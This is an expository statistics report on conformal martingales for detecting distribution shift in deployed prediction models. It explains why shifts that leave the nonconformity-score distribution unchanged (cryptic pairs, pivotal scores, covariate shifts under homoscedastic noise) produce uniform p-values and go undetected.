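# Distribution shifts that conformal martingales cannot detect because the nonconformity scores keep their distribution

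## How a conformal martingale turns data into evidence of change

A conformal martingale is a running measure of the evidence that a stream of data has changed its distribution. It is mainly used to monitor prediction models after deployment. A model trained on one population of patients or images is reliable only while new cases resemble the old ones. Its operator wants to know soon after the resemblance ends, in order to retrain the model or pass the cases to a person. Vladimir Vovk, Ilia Nouretdinov and Alexander Gammerman introduced the method in 2003. It grew out of conformal prediction, which turns a model's prediction into a set of plausible labels and guarantees how often such sets contain the true label. The method has since been implemented in software. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, mentions a Microsoft Azure module for anomalies in time series, and *Conformal Anomaly Detection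 in Python* (2026) describes a package with three ready-made conformal martingales.

Each example in the data is usually a pair (x, y) of an input x, such as a medical scan, and a label y, such as a diagnosis. In a covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the distribution of the label given the input does not, as when a clinic begins to see older patients but patients of a given age fall ill as often as before. In a label shift, the proportions of the classes change but the distribution of the inputs within each class does not, as when a disease becomes more common but looks the same in those who have it. Concept shift here means a change in the distribution of the label given the input, though some of Vovk's papers use the term for a change in the distribution of the inputs given the label. A conformal martingale does not assume any of these kinds of shift or require knowledge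 of the distribution before or after the change. It tests only the hypothesis that the examples are exchangeable.

### Exchangeability

A sequence of examples is exchangeable if its joint probability is the same in every order. For three tosses of a coin, heads-heads-tails must be as probable as heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. The main case is independent draws from one distribution, which are always exchangeable. By a theorem of de Finetti, every exchangeable distribution over infinite sequences is a mixture of distributions of this kind. In *Testing exchangeability*, Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) give the example of picking at random between a coin with a 30% chance of heads and one with a 70% chance, then tossing the chosen coin forever. The tosses are not independent, since the early ones give evidence about which coin was picked, but they are exchangeable because the same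 results are equally probable in any order.

A change of distribution partway through the stream normally breaks exchangeability, because early and late examples then differ systematically. Randomly shuffling a dataset makes it exchangeable whatever its source, so experimenters can run the same test on the original order and on a shuffled copy as a control.

### From example to rank

The first step is to give each example a nonconformity score, a number that measures how unusual the example looks. In this report, a higher score means a more unusual example, though some authors use conformity scores, where higher means more typical. For a model that predicts a quantity, a common score is the absolute error, the distance between the true label and the prediction. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues, 2012) scores an image of a handwritten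 digit by dividing its distance to the nearest image with the same label by its distance to the nearest image with a different label. A 7 that is closer to an image of another digit than to any other 7 therefore scores above 1.

A score is fixed if its function is chosen before monitoring starts. The digit score is not fixed, because an image's nearest neighbours change as data arrive. The theory allows such refitting as long as the score function does not depend on the order of the examples seen so far.

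The second step replaces the newest score by its rank among all the scores so far. After n examples, the conformal p-value is

p_n = (number of scores above the newest + τ × number of scores equal to the newest) / n,

where τ is a fresh random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The newest score counts as equal to itself, so the second number is at least 1. Suppose that the earlier scores are 0.3, 1.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and that the new score is 0.9. One score, 1.1, lies above it, and only the new score equals it. The p-value is therefore (1 + τ)/5, somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4. A small p-value means that few earlier examples looked as strange as the new one.

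Cubing every score in this example doesn't change the p-value. The earlier scores become 0.027, 1.331, 0.343 and 0.008, the new one becomes 0.729, and exactly one score is still larger than it. The same holds for any strictly increasing transformation, so the p-values don't depend on the score's units or the spacing between its values.

If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. They are uniform because the newest of n examples is equally likely to have any of the n ranks. If k − 1 scores are higher than its score and there are no ties, the p-value is uniformly distributed between (k − 1)/n and k/n. Each of these n intervals has probability 1/n, and together they cover the range from 0 to 1.

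The p-values' independence is more surprising, because every p-value after the first reuses all the earlier examples. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) proves it for p-values without the random number, assuming that no two scores are equal. A later p-value depends on the first n examples only as an unordered collection, because the order in which they arrived doesn't affect the rank of a later score. The p-value at step n depends on which member of that collection arrived last. Under exchangeability, the collection gives no information about which member that was, so the later p-values give no information about the p-value at step n.

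The argument requires adding each new score to the pool. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that p-values become dependent if the operator compares every new score with a fixed reference set. But after a change, the new scores gradually fill the growing pool and begin to look typical, an effect that *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) discusses as test-time contamination. The remedy it discusses is to keep the reference set fixed and add a penalty that accounts for the error in estimating the reference distribution.

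### From rank to bet

Whatever the distribution of the data, the p-values have a known distribution under the hypothesis, and a gambler can bet against it. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and, before each p-value arrives, chooses a betting function f that is nonnegative and integrates to 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. When the p-value p arrives, the capital is multiplied by f(p). If p is uniform, the expected multiplier is the integral of f, which is 1, so the game is fair. The capital after n steps, S_n = f_1(p_1) × … × f_n(p_n), is the conformal martingale. A martingale is a process whose expected next value, given its past, equals its present value.

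A simple choice is f(p) = 0.5 p^(−1/2), the ε = 0.5 case of the family εp^(ε−1) that Vovk and colleagues proposed in 2003. A p-value of 0.04 multiplies the capital by 2.5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. The gambler is thus betting that strange examples will be more frequent than they should be.

Under uniform p-values, this bet typically loses. The logarithm of the multiplier is ln 0.5 − 0.5 ln p, and since −ln p has mean 1, log capital changes by an average of −0.693 + 0.5, or about −0.19, per step. After 100 steps, a typical gambler holds a few billionths of the initial stake. The expected capital is still 1 because a few very lucky gamblers hold enough to make up for the rest.

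If the p-values are not uniform, the capital can grow. Fedorova and colleagues, and Vovk in *Testing randomness*, use the classical gambling result that when the p-values have density ρ, the betting function with the highest expected growth in log capital is ρ itself. The expected growth per step is then the KL divergence of ρ from the uniform distribution, which is the average log likelihood ratio between the two distributions, in nats. Suppose that after a change the p-values follow the density 0.5 p^(−1/2), so that half of them fall below 0.25. The betting function equal to this density then gains about 0.31 nats per step on average, and the capital climbs from 1 to 100 in about 15 steps.

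That bet profits only from small p-values. If a change makes examples look more ordinary than before, the p-values cluster near 1 and the gambler loses money faster than usual. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses the Simple Jumper, which divides the capital equally among three accounts. One account bets on small p-values with the function 1 − (p − 0.5), another bets on large ones with 1 + (p − 0.5), and the third does not bet. At every step, the scheme redistributes 1% of the money equally among the accounts, so that none stays empty if conditions change. Fedorova and colleagues instead estimated the density of past p-values and used it as the next betting function. Their method can profit from a peak anywhere between 0 and 1 if the peak persists.

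Such bets can produce very strong evidence. In one of Vovk's experiments, the capital reached 4.71 × 10^18 on 9,298 digits collected by the US Postal Service, in their original order, but ended at 0.0142 on a shuffled copy. Vovk, Petej and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, then tested them on a stream in which red wines followed white ones. With a random forest as the model and the signed prediction error as the score, the capital rose to about 10^70.

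The detection delay on the wine data also depends heavily on the score. In a second experiment, with an alarm at a capital of 100, the median delay was 70 red wines for the signed error of the random forest and 222 for its absolute error. It was 29 for a score that ignored the labels and measured only the distance from an input to the nearest training input. All these runs used the same betting scheme and the same wines.

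### When to raise the alarm

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, is the standard way to decide how large the capital must be before an operator should believe that something has changed. For a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1, the probability of ever reaching a level c is at most 1/c. To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the capital reaches c. Stopping does not make a fair game favourable, so the expected final capital is at most 1. Because the capital is never negative, its expected final value is also at least c times the probability of reaching c, so that probability is at most 1/c.

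An operator who tolerates a false-alarm probability of α can therefore raise the alarm when the capital reaches 1/α, which is 100 for α = 1%. The false-alarm probability stays at or below α however long the stream runs and however often the operator checks, whereas an ordinary significance test controls it only at a single sample size.

The true probability of a false alarm is often lower still. In *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026) account for the difference exactly by splitting the initial capital of 1 into four parts: the threshold times the probability of crossing it by some time N, the expected overshoot beyond the threshold, the expected losses from any bets that are worse than fair, and the expected capital on paths that have not crossed by time N. For the bet 0.5 p^(−1/2) under uniform p-values, every bet is fair, so the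 third part is zero, and the fourth shrinks to zero as N grows. The overshoot therefore accounts for the whole difference. Because the gains in log capital come from an exponential distribution, which is memoryless, the capital at the moment of crossing averages exactly twice the threshold c. The probability of a false alarm is then 1/(2c), or 0.5% at a threshold of 100 instead of the permitted 1%.

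A more serious problem is delay. The gambler, who has been losing 0.19 nats per step, must win all of it back before the alarm can sound. In the example above, a change at the start would take about 15 steps to detect. After 1,000 steps without a change, the typical log capital is −193, and at 0.31 nats per step, it takes about 640 steps to reach a capital of 100, even if the new scores never start to look normal. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that the delay of the standard method can grow in proportion to the time before the change.

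Their remedy is to start a new gambler at every step and to combine the capitals with weights that sum to at most 1, which preserves the bound on false alarms. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. In a simulation where the mean of a normal distribution moved by 1.2 standard deviations, the median delay was up to about 350 times shorter than with a single gambler. (They also prove an impossibility result for a changepoint at a fixed time, which bears on how much any such method can achieve.)

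Older restarting procedures, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, compare the present capital with its earlier values. They provide a different guarantee, that the average time to a false alarm is at least some chosen number γ. They respond more quickly to late changes, but false alarms may eventually occur. All these procedures take the same p-values as input, so restarting can reduce the delay in detecting a change but cannot add evidence that the p-values lack.

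### Why the gambler must not see the data

Betting on the examples themselves, instead of on their ranks, cannot produce evidence against exchangeability, at least if the capital must be a nonnegative supermartingale under every exchangeable distribution. (A supermartingale is a process whose expected next value, given the past, is at most its present value, so the game is fair or unfavorable to the bettor.) Ramdas and colleagues prove this for binary sequences by showing that every such process is nonincreasing with respect to the full history of the data. The capital therefore never rises above its initial value of 1, and a test based on it has no power against any alternative.

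Suppose a gambler watching the tosses of a coin has capital M, which will become a if the next toss is heads and b if it is tails. Whatever the tosses so far, the hypothesis still includes coins with every probability q of heads strictly between 0 and 1, and the game must not favour the gambler under any of them. Hence qa + (1 − q)b ≤ M for every such q. Letting q approach 1 gives a ≤ M, and letting q approach 0 gives b ≤ M, so neither outcome can increase the capital. *The power of forgetting in statistical hypothesis testing* (Vovk, 2023) gives the general result that a gambler who forgets nothing can never increase their capital if the hypothesis places no restriction on the distribution of a single observation.

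Ramdas and colleagues reach the result by a longer route. They show that a process that is a supermartingale under two distributions is also a supermartingale under any scheme that follows one of them for a while and then switches to the other, even if the switch depends on the data. Switching between coins of different bias at every toss can imitate any binary sequence. A process that is a supermartingale under all exchangeable distributions is therefore a supermartingale under all distributions, including those it should detect.

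Vovk gives two reasons why conformal martingales can place bets that are fair for every possible coin. They use less information than the full history, and they use the random numbers τ. A gambler who sees only the p-values faces one known distribution, the uniform, instead of all possible coins, so bets that win on some p-values and lose on others can be fair.

Two coin tosses are enough to show the effect. Let heads score 1 and tails 0, and suppose the gambler uses the bet 0.5 p^(−1/2) on the second toss. If both tosses agree, the second p-value is uniform and the expected multiplier is 1. If tails comes first and then heads, the p-value is τ/2 and the expected multiplier is about 1.41. If heads comes first and then tails, the p-value is (1 + τ)/2 and the expected multiplier is about 0.59. Under exchangeability the two mixed orders are equally probable, and 1.41 and 0.59 average to 1, so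 the game is fair. It would not be fair for someone who had seen the first toss. If a coin that nearly always lands heads came up tails first, that person would expect to gain about 41% on the second toss. The first p-value does not reveal the first toss, because with only one score in the pool it equals τ whether the coin landed heads or tails.

A conformal martingale keeps only the p-values and discards the raw data, which limits one of its guarantees. Ramdas and colleagues point out that, under exchangeability, the expected capital at the moment of stopping is guaranteed to be at most 1 only if the decision to stop depends on the p-values alone. If an operator uses the raw data to decide when to read off the capital, this bound may not hold. The guarantee for an alarm at 1/α still holds, because Ville's inequality limits the chance that the capital ever reaches that threshold under exchangeability.

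Ramdas and colleagues instead keep the full data and construct a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time, although it is not a supermartingale. They designed it for sequences in which each toss depends on the previous one, but it also responded strongly when a coin's probability of heads changed from 0.1 to 0.4 after 5,000 tosses. Vovk replies that the construction works for exchangeability only in toy situations. It compares the data with the best-fitting distribution in the hypothesis, and for real-valued observations the hypothesis contains so many distributions that the comparison yields no evidence.

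In the coin problem, keeping only the ranks loses little of the available evidence. Vovk (2021), in *Conformal testing in a binary model situation*, simulated the same change, with another 5,000 tosses after it, and designed a conformal martingale knowing both probabilities and the time of the change. Its median final value was about 10^269, against about 10^275 for a benchmark that indicates the best attainable result.

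A score equal to a coin toss preserves all of the toss, but a score that reduces an image or a patient record to one number discards much of the information before any ranking or betting begins. Exchangeability implies uniform p-values, but Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) stresses in *Conformal Blindness* that the converse is false. If the data distribution changes but the score distribution does not, the p-values stay uniform and the gambler cannot expect to profit.

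## Why an unchanged score distribution makes a shift undetectable

A conformal martingale uses only the score of each example, so its ability to detect a shift depends entirely on the sequence of scores. Suppose the score function is fixed and the examples are independent, with the example at time t drawn from a distribution P_t that may change over time. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) shows that if the score has the same distribution under every P_t, the conformal p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, just as they would be if the data distribution had never changed.

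Each score depends only on its own example, so independent examples have independent scores. By assumption, the scores also share one distribution, so they are IID even though the examples are not. The standard theorem on conformal p-values therefore applies if we treat the scores as the data and use each one as its own nonconformity score. This leaves the ranks unchanged, so the p-values for the original examples are independent and uniform.

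Suppose a clinic's patients are 40% type A, 30% type B, 20% type C and 10% type D, and the monitor gives A and B a score of 0.2 and C and D a score of 0.9. Then A and C disappear, and the clinic sees 70% B and 30% D. The types that made up 60% of the original population are gone, but 70% of patients still score 0.2 and 30% still score 0.9, so the p-values behave as before.

The proof also holds if the mix of patients drifts slowly, jumps every week or differs for each patient, as long as the probability of a score of 0.2 stays at 70%.

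### What becomes of the alarm

The result concerns the joint distribution of all the p-values, so it applies to every monitor that uses only the p-values. CUSUM, Shiryaev–Roberts, restarted martingales and betting functions learned from past p-values all behave after a hidden shift as they would without one. Even a gambler who knows both distributions and the exact time of the change still faces uniform p-values, so the betting function with the highest expected growth in log capital is the constant 1, which means not betting.

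An operator who raises the alarm when the capital reaches 1/α therefore has the same probability of an alarm with a hidden shift as without one, and by Ville's inequality that probability is at most α. An alarm after a late shift is usually even less likely. If the capital is S when a hidden shift occurs, the probability that it ever reaches 100 afterwards is at most S/100, because the game remains fair. For S = 0.01, this probability is at most 1 in 10,000.

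CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts eventually raise false alarms even on unchanged data, so they will also eventually raise an alarm after a hidden shift, but the shift does not affect when that alarm occurs.

### Cryptic pairs and the hidden class

In *Conformal Blindness* (January 2026), Hallberg Szabadváry calls two distributions an A-cryptic pair, where A is the score, if the p-values remain independent and uniform when the data change from one distribution to the other. The paper gives equal score distributions as a sufficient condition and constructs such pairs from Gaussian distributions. The paper on blind spots starts from the scores instead and defines the hidden class of P, written [P]_A, as the set of all distributions under which A has the same distribution as under P.

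In the clinic, the hidden class contains every mix in which A and B together make up 70% and C and D together 30%. The share of A among the patients who score 0.2 and the share of C among those who score 0.9 can each take any value. In general, a distribution splits into the distribution of its scores and, for each score, a distribution over the examples with that score. A hidden shift keeps the distribution of scores and may change the distributions over examples in any way.

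By this definition, reversing a hidden shift gives another hidden shift, and so does following one with a second. Any mixture of two members of a hidden class is also a member, so if a clinic gradually replaces one population with another from the same class, the monitor can't detect the change at any stage. The class also stays the same if the operator replaces the score with any one-to-one function of it, even one that changes the order of the scores. Such a replacement therefore can't expose a hidden shift, although it can change how quickly the gambler detects a visible one.

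### Do uniform p-values imply equal score distributions?

The two definitions agree only if the converse also holds, so that uniform p-values imply equal score distributions. Hallberg Szabadváry states this for independent data but does not prove it. For an infinite stream, the proof uses the long-run distribution of the pooled scores.

Suppose that T examples arrive before the change and infinitely many after it, that no two scores are equal, and that all the p-values are independent and uniform. Then every ordering of the first n scores is equally probable, so the first score, which came before the change, is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n. As n grows, the distribution of its rank divided by n approaches a uniform distribution.

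As new scores enter the pool, the T old ones become a negligible part of it. By the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem, the share of the pool below any value x then approaches G(x), the probability that a new score is below x. The relative place of the first score, a, therefore approaches G(a), so G(a) must be uniform. For a continuous G, this happens only if G is the distribution function of a, so the old and new scores have the same distribution. Breaking ties at random extends the argument to scores that can be equal.

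Related theorems cover tests that compare a new item with a separate reference sample. In *A Family of Exact Goodness-of-Fit Tests for High-Dimensional Discrete Distributions*, Saad, Freer and colleagues (2019) rank an item from one distribution among m items from another. They prove that when the set of possible values is finite or countable, the rank is uniform for every m if and only if the two distributions are equal. Their proof uses the same limit. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) proves a similar result for a method that checks statistical software by ranking a known parameter value among simulated ones. If the ranks become uniform as the number of simulations grows, the exact, continuous version of the check also succeeds.

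By the converse, a visible shift disturbs the p-values somewhere, but this does not guarantee that a monitor will find the disturbance. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that, if the change comes after a fixed number of examples, no detector with a false-alarm probability of at most α under every distribution is guaranteed to find every change, however long it runs. This holds even for detectors that use the raw data.

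A stream with a change at time T differs from an unchanged stream of new data only in its first T examples. Suppose that T is 100 and that the new distribution differs from the old one in only one example in 10,000. With a probability of about 99%, the first 100 examples could equally well have come from the new distribution. If a detector raises an alarm on unchanged new data with a probability of at most 1%, it therefore raises one on the changed stream with a probability of at most about 2%, however much data follows the change. Larger changes can be detected with a much higher probability, but even with unlimited new data that probability stays below 1 unless the new distribution can produce something that was impossible under the old one.

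### What a short history conceals

When there are few old scores, the next p-value can remain uniform even if the score distribution changes drastically. Let F be the distribution function of the old scores, which we assume is continuous. Let U = F(new score), the fraction of the old population that scores below the new example. If the score distribution has not changed, U is uniform.

The monitor doesn't know F and has only n old scores. Given U, each of them lies below the new score with probability U, independently of the others, so the number that do has a binomial distribution. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, use this fact to study how well prediction intervals built from ranks work when the new value follows a different distribution. Averaging over U, the probability that exactly k of the n old scores lie below the new one is

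C(n, k) × E[U^k (1 − U)^(n−k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n and E denotes the average. The expression inside the brackets is a polynomial of degree n in U. Its average therefore depends only on the first n moments of U, the averages of U, U², and so on up to U^n. For a uniform variable, these are 1/2, 1/3, and so on up to 1/(n + 1). If U has the same first n moments, every k from 0 to n has probability 1/(n + 1), and the first new p-value is exactly uniform. The reverse is also true, because the n + 1 polynomials can be combined to give any polynomial of degree n or less, including each power of U.

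For example, suppose that U is either 0.211 or 0.789 (exactly, 1/2 ± 1/√12), with probability 1/2 each. If the old scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the new scores take only these two values. The first three moments of U are still 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, the same as for a uniform variable. The first new p-value is therefore exactly uniform after one, two or three old scores.

With four old scores, the match fails because the fourth moment of U is about 0.194 instead of 0.2. The new score should have a 20% chance of taking each rank among the five, but the probabilities from lowest to highest are 19.4%, 22.2%, 16.7%, 22.2% and 19.4%. A gambler who knew these probabilities would expect to gain only about 0.0055 nats from this p-value, whereas raising the capital from 1 to 100 takes 4.6 nats. With thousands of old scores, the first new p-value would almost certainly be close to 0.211 or 0.789,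 and the same gambler could win a great deal from it.

The two values in the example come from Gauss's rule for numerical integration. With m values and suitable probabilities, the same rule matches the first 2m − 1 moments of a uniform variable. Scores that used to vary continuously could therefore collapse to 50 values without changing the distribution of the first new p-value, even after a history of 99 scores.

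This kind of concealment does not last. In the example with three old scores, the second new p-value is not uniform, because the pool now contains a new score. The second new score has an 18.5% chance of being the highest of the five and the same chance of being the lowest, where a uniform p-value would require 20%. A true hidden shift leaves every p-value uniform, however long the history.

Saad and colleagues use two distributions on the integers to show how the amount of reference data affects their test. Both are symmetric around zero with four peaks, one near ±10 and ±20 and the other near ±10 and ±25. Because of the symmetry, an item from one distribution is equally likely to lie above or below an item from the other, so the first moment of U matches. With one reference item per observation, the test had no power at any sample size. With two it had a little, and with 30 it had the most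 power of any version they tried. They also prove that if the ranks are not uniform for some number of reference items, they are not uniform for any larger number. This agrees with the condition on moments, since a mismatch among the first n moments is also a mismatch among the first n + 1.

### Shared scores are the cause

Reducing an example to one score does not by itself create hidden shifts, because a single number can hold all the information in an example. Hallberg Szabadváry, in contrast, explains the size of the blind spot by this compression, which turns the 784 pixels of a small image into one number. Take two coordinates between 0 and 1 and interleave their digits, so that 0.27 and 0.91 become 0.2971. (Numbers with two decimal expansions, such as 0.5 and 0.4999…, need a rule that picks one.) The odd digits give back the first coordinate and the even digits the second. No two points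 share a score, so the score distribution determines the data distribution completely. Each hidden class then has only one member, and there are no hidden shifts.

Hidden shifts arise because different examples can have the same score. Moving probability from one such example to another leaves the score distribution unchanged. Cryptic pairs therefore exist whenever the score is not one-to-one, which answers a question left open in Hallberg Szabadváry's January paper, at least for fixed scores and independent data. They exist even for scores based on flexible models such as random forests and neural networks, where the paper suggested they might be rare or even impossible. A random forest gives the same prediction throughout whole regions of inputs, and no continuous real-valued function of two or more real variables is one-to-one. It is still uncertain how often the shifts that occur in practice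 fall into a hidden class, or close to one.

A score like the interleaved digits would be a poor remedy, because a one-to-one score guarantees that every shift changes the score distribution, but not that the change is easy to find. The test by Saad and colleagues works with any strict ordering of the possible values, but they found that its power depends heavily on the ordering. In one of their examples, the values are strings of 16 binary digits. All 65,536 strings are equally probable at first, and after the change only those with an odd number of ones occur.

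One ordering places all strings with an even number of ones before all strings with an odd number. After a long history, nearly all new p-values then fall in the same half of the interval from 0 to 1. A gambler who bets everything on that half doubles the capital at almost every step and passes 100 after seven wins.

The other ordering is alphabetical, as in a dictionary. Neighbouring strings such as 0000000000000000 and 0000000000000001 then differ only in the last digit, so the change removes exactly one string from each such pair. The share of strings below any given point moves by at most 1/65,536, and the p-values now avoid half of a very large number of narrow slots. To exploit the empty slots with a fixed betting function, a gambler needs about a billion old examples, enough to shrink the random error in an example's position to the width of one slot. Both orderings are one-to-one,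 and neither hides the shift.

These problems hardly arise for coin tosses, because a toss has only two possible values and can serve as its own score. *Power and limitations of conformal martingales* (Vovk, 2019) compares conformal martingales with unrestricted tests of exchangeability on sequences of N tosses. For any set of sequences whose probability is at most ε under every exchangeable distribution, Vovk constructs a conformal martingale that starts at 1 and reaches at least 1/(Nε) on every sequence in the set. With N = 1,000 and ε equal to one in a billion, the martingale reaches at least a million. Vovk calls the bound crude, but it shows that ranking and betting need not lose much of the evidence when different examples have different scores.

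### The role of independence

The proof that the shift is undetectable uses independence to get from the distribution of each score to the distribution of the whole sequence. Exchangeable scores would be enough, since the theorem on p-values requires nothing more. The examples can therefore depend on one another in ways the scores do not reflect. For instance, if the score is a model's prediction error, the inputs could become seasonal, and the change would stay undetectable as long as the errors remained independent with the same distribution. The score function must also be fixed, because refitting it makes each score depend on other examples too.

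If the scores become dependent, however, a shift can be detected even though the score distribution is unchanged. Suppose the scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 until the change, and afterwards alternate between the lower and upper halves of that range, with a coin toss deciding which half comes first. Each score on its own is still uniform. But after a long history, a p-value below 0.5 is almost always followed by one above 0.5, and vice versa. A gambler who bets on this alternation can double the capital at nearly every step.

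## Changes in the inputs that the score ignores

In regression, the usual nonconformity scores measure how far a label lies from its prediction. If the predictions are equally accurate for all inputs, a covariate shift of any size leaves the distribution of the scores unchanged. Hallberg Szabadváry showed this in January 2026 with two normally distributed variables.

### A line of hidden shifts

In the demonstration, the input X and the label Y are single numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 1/2. Given an input x, the label is normally distributed with mean x/2 and variance 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4. The nonconformity score is 1/f(y | x), where f(y | x) is the conditional density at the actual label, so less typical examples get higher scores.

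In *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) prove that this score is optimal for prediction: among all methods whose prediction sets are valid for every exchangeable distribution, the method with this score has the smallest sets on average. So neither a crude score nor an inaccurate model explains why the shift goes undetected.

In the example, the density is

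f(y | x) = (1/√(1.5π)) × exp(−(y − x/2)²/1.5).

The density depends on x and y only through the residual y − x/2, the difference between the label and its prediction, and decreases as the absolute residual |y − x/2| grows. The inverse density therefore ranks examples in the same order as the absolute residual, so both scores give the same p-values.

Suppose now that the means of X and Y change while their variances and correlation stay the same. For normal variables with means μ_X and μ_Y, standard deviations σ_X and σ_Y, and correlation ρ, the covariance is ρσ_Xσ_Y and the average label at input x is

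μ_Y + ρ(σ_Y/σ_X)(x − μ_X).

This is a straight line in x. Its slope does not contain the means, so the line stays where it was if its height at x = 0 does. That height is μ_Y − ρ(σ_Y/σ_X)μ_X, which stays the same exactly when

change in μ_Y = ρ(σ_Y/σ_X) × change in μ_X.

The variance of the labels around the line, (1 − ρ²)σ_Y², does not contain the means either. Under this condition, the distribution of the label given the input is therefore the same as before, and the shift is a pure covariate shift. In the example, the mean of Y must move half as far as the mean of X. (The paper writes the covariance simply as ρ, which makes no difference here because both variances are 1.)

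Hallberg Szabadváry simulated two such changes, each with 10,000 examples before and 10,000 after, and monitored the p-values with the Simple Jumper. In the first simulation, the means moved from (0, 0) to (2, 2), which is off the line, and the capital ended above 10^255. In the second, they moved from (0, 0) to (20, 10), which is on the line, and the capital kept falling. The histogram of p-values stayed almost flat in the second simulation, even though the old and new examples formed two completely separate clusters.

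Adding 20 to every x and 10 to every y leaves the residual y − x/2 unchanged, whereas adding 2 to both raises it by 1, or about 1.15 of its standard deviations. When the new examples' scores are compared with a large pool of old scores, their average p-value is then about 0.33 instead of 0.5, so a gambler who bets on small p-values wins steadily.

The score depends only on the vertical distance from the line. A move to (0, 1) or (22, 12) would also raise the average residual by 1, so the p-values would have the same distribution as after the move to (2, 2). So even a very large capital does not show how far the inputs have moved.

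### From the line to every covariate shift

The line contains only a small part of the shifts that leave this score's distribution unchanged. Shifts on the line change the means but keep the variances and the correlation, which simplifies the algebra but isn't necessary for the score to keep its distribution. At every x, the residual is normal with mean 0 and variance 3/4, so the score has the same distribution at every x. After a covariate shift, the probability that the score exceeds some value s is the average, over the new inputs, of the probability at each input. These probabilities are all equal, so their average is the same for every distribution of inputs.

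The inputs could therefore split into two distant groups, collapse to a single value or stop being normal. If the standard deviation of X triples, for example, the variance of Y rises from 1 to 3 (9/4 from the line and 3/4 from the noise), and the correlation between X and Y rises from 0.5 to about 0.87. The label still depends on the input exactly as before, and the p-values remain uniform, but an analyst who plotted the data would probably conclude that the relation between input and label had become stronger.

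In the October paper, Hallberg Szabadváry illustrates the general point with a Gaussian example with a correlation of 0.8. The score keeps the size of the residual but loses its sign and the distribution of X. The argument also holds without normal distributions whenever the label equals a prediction plus noise, the noise has the same distribution at every input, and the score is the absolute residual from that prediction.

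A score is called pivotal if its distribution does not depend on the input (Laplante, 2026, *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores*). By the averaging argument above, no covariate shift changes the distribution of a fixed pivotal score. If the score is not pivotal, at least some covariate shifts do change its distribution. For instance, if scores tend to be higher for some group of inputs, a stream containing only that group has a different score distribution from the original stream.

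Researchers on conformal prediction often try to make their scores pivotal, meaning that the score has the same distribution at every input, because they want prediction sets to be equally reliable for every kind of input. For independent draws from one distribution and a fixed score, Laplante proves that the prediction set contains the true label with the same probability at every input, for all sample sizes and confidence levels, if and only if the score is pivotal. If a designer fully achieves this, the monitor cannot detect any covariate shift. In practice, designers cannot do so without knowing the data distribution, since only a constant score is pivotal under every distribution.

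### When the noise is uneven

The argument fails if labels are harder to predict for some inputs than for others. In an example by Laplante, the input x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the label has a Laplace distribution centered at 0 with scale 1/(x + 1), so it varies more when x is small. The absolute residual exceeds a value t with probability e^(−(x+1)t). It is above 1 for 37% of examples with inputs near 0, 14% of those with inputs near 1, and 23% of all examples. If the inputs gather near 0, the share of large scores rises, and the monitor can detect the shift even though the relation between input and label has not changed.

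Multiplying the residual by x + 1, which divides it by the local noise level, hides the shift again, because the new score exceeds t with probability e^(−t) at every input. *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2023) proves that the same method works for any labels of the form μ(x) + σ(x)ε, where μ(x) is the average label at x, σ(x) is the local noise level and the noise ε has the same distribution everywhere. Dividing the residual by σ(x) leaves only ε, or its absolute value.

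The density score behaves differently from both. Tibshirani and colleagues show that for normal noise it ranks examples by

(y − f(x))² / (2σ(x)²) + log σ(x),

where f(x) is the average label at x. If σ is constant, the second term is too, and the ranks are those of the absolute residual. If σ varies, the first term is still pivotal, but the second raises the score of every example in a noisy region.

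Suppose all inputs so far came from a region where the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and they then move to a region where it is 2. An example in the new region whose label exactly equals its prediction has a density score of log 2, or 0.69. About 24% of the old examples score higher, so even this example has a p-value of only about 0.24 at first. The average p-value in the new region is about 0.16 under the density score and 0.30 under the absolute residual, but it stays at 0.5 under the residual divided by the local noise level. If the inputs move in the opposite direction, the averages are 0.84, 0.70 and 0.5, so a gambler needs to bet on large p-values to detect the move.

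Operators usually choose between these scores by their prediction intervals. In a simulation by Tibshirani and colleagues, in which the noise grew steadily with the input, intervals from the scaled residual were on average about 12.5% wider than those from the density score. But the density score's intervals are narrower because they cover fewer labels in noisy regions. The density score also gives the monitor some sensitivity to covariate shifts, which an operator loses by choosing the scaled residual for its even coverage.

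Scaling doesn't make a score pivotal if the shape of the noise also varies with the input, such as when it is symmetric for some inputs and skewed for others. Laplante describes a stronger method, distributional conformal prediction, which replaces each label with its quantile level in the conditional distribution given the input. A label at the 80th percentile for its input becomes 0.8, and the score is the distance from 0.5. If the conditional distributions are continuous and the model's estimates of them are exact, the quantile level is uniform at every input, so a covariate shift doesn't change the score's distribution, whatever the shape of the noise.

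Even when the noise level varies across inputs, some covariate shifts leave the distribution of the absolute residual unchanged. Dewolf and colleagues consider two inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, with noise that grows with the distance of the second input from 0.5. If all examples with a second input above 0.5 disappear, the remaining half has the same mix of noise levels as the whole, so the absolute residuals keep their distribution and the shift is hidden. If only the examples with a second input below 0.2 remain, noisy examples are overrepresented, which changes the distribution of the residuals and makes the shift detectable.

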